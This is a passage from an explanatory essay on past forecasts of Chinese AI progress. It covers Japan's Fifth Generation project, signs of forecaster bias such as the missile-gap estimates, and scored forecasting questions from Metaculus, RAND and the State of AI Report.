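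John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, saw the weakness early. In a draft archived by SAILDART, *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he wrote that the Japanese would probably succeed in building the machines, but that common-sense reasoning required discoveries nobody could schedule. When he visited the project and asked who was working on that problem, he was told that no one was.

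The project had some benefits. It trained at least hundreds of engineers, and the British computer scientist Philip Treleaven wrote in his *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the planning behind it was especially valuable.

Like the early forecasts about China, the alarm about Japan assumed that the technology of the day would stay important. Americans acted on the warning, but the Japanese project failed mainly because of its own choices, which is a reason not to credit warnings too readily for a rival's failure. Still, Japan's failure is a weak reason to expect China to fail. The Japanese government committed one project to one approach for ten years, while China has many competing companies, several of which switched to language models soon after ChatGPT's release.

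### How to tell bias from error

Many people who made claims about Chinese AI had something to gain. Work's commission wanted a bigger Pentagon budget for AI, and Jensen Huang wanted to sell chips in China. David Sacks opposed regulation, and Kai-Fu Lee had a company to fund. Their claims were not necessarily wrong because of this, and Work's overall judgment in 2021 was right.

Stronger evidence of bias would be people with the same information reaching different conclusions that match their interests. The estimates behind the missile gap come close. In one from 1960, the Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger Soviet threat, expected about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. But in an earlier estimate, approved in February 1960, the State Department sided with the Air Force's higher range, although it did not buy missiles. Even 50 was far too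 many, so budgets can explain the disagreement better than they can explain why all of them overestimated.

Another sign would be a person whose estimates always err in the direction that suits them. Sacks does not quite fit this pattern. A short Chinese lag helped his case against regulation, yet in June 2026 he raised his estimate of it from 3–6 months to 6–9 months. Huang's claim that China would win looks more suspicious, because Nvidia softened it within hours, when nothing about Chinese AI had changed. The softening suggests concern about how the remark sounded, but does not show what Huang believed.

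The best proof would be a private estimate that contradicted a public one. Historians of the missile gap can look for one because the CIA has released some 200 documents about it. AI companies have published very little of what they tell their own boards about Chinese competitors.

### Forecasting contests

A few forecasting sites have asked the public about Chinese models, and the table lists three of their questions. The squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

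| Question | Forecast | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be a frontier Chinese model before 2027? (Metaculus, January 2024) | 81% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Will a Chinese model reach Chatbot Arena's top three within 12 months? (RAND, November 2024) | 24% | Yes | 0.58 |
| Will a Chinese model outscore every OpenAI model on Chatbot Arena at the end of March 2025? (Metaculus, March 2025) | 26% | No | 0.07 |

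The crowd's forecast was least accurate just before R1's release. It had fallen three percentage points since the end of October, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, and one participant put the chance at only 4%. R1 reached third place on January 23, 2025, and the initiative then closed the question more than eight months early.

Metaculus forecasters did not overreact to R1. In March, when many commentators thought the gap had closed, 32 forecasters on the site gave a Chinese model about a one-in-four chance of beating all of OpenAI's models. The group scored 49.9 on Metaculus's scale, where a 50% guess earns zero and a perfect forecast earns 100.

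The 81% forecast is less impressive than it looks, because "frontier" must have meant something easier than matching the best American model. The question, Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024), resolved as yes in February 2024, five weeks after it opened and three months before DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions and grades them. It counted 31 of its 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024 as correct, or 53%, but only 38% of those about geopolitics. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese developer would overtake American developers on a major leaderboard. Before the result was known, the report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* specified that the ranking had to cover broad ability and that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." In 2026 the report graded the prediction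 as correct because K3 had come first in Arena's web development ranking, although that was a miss by the report's own standard.
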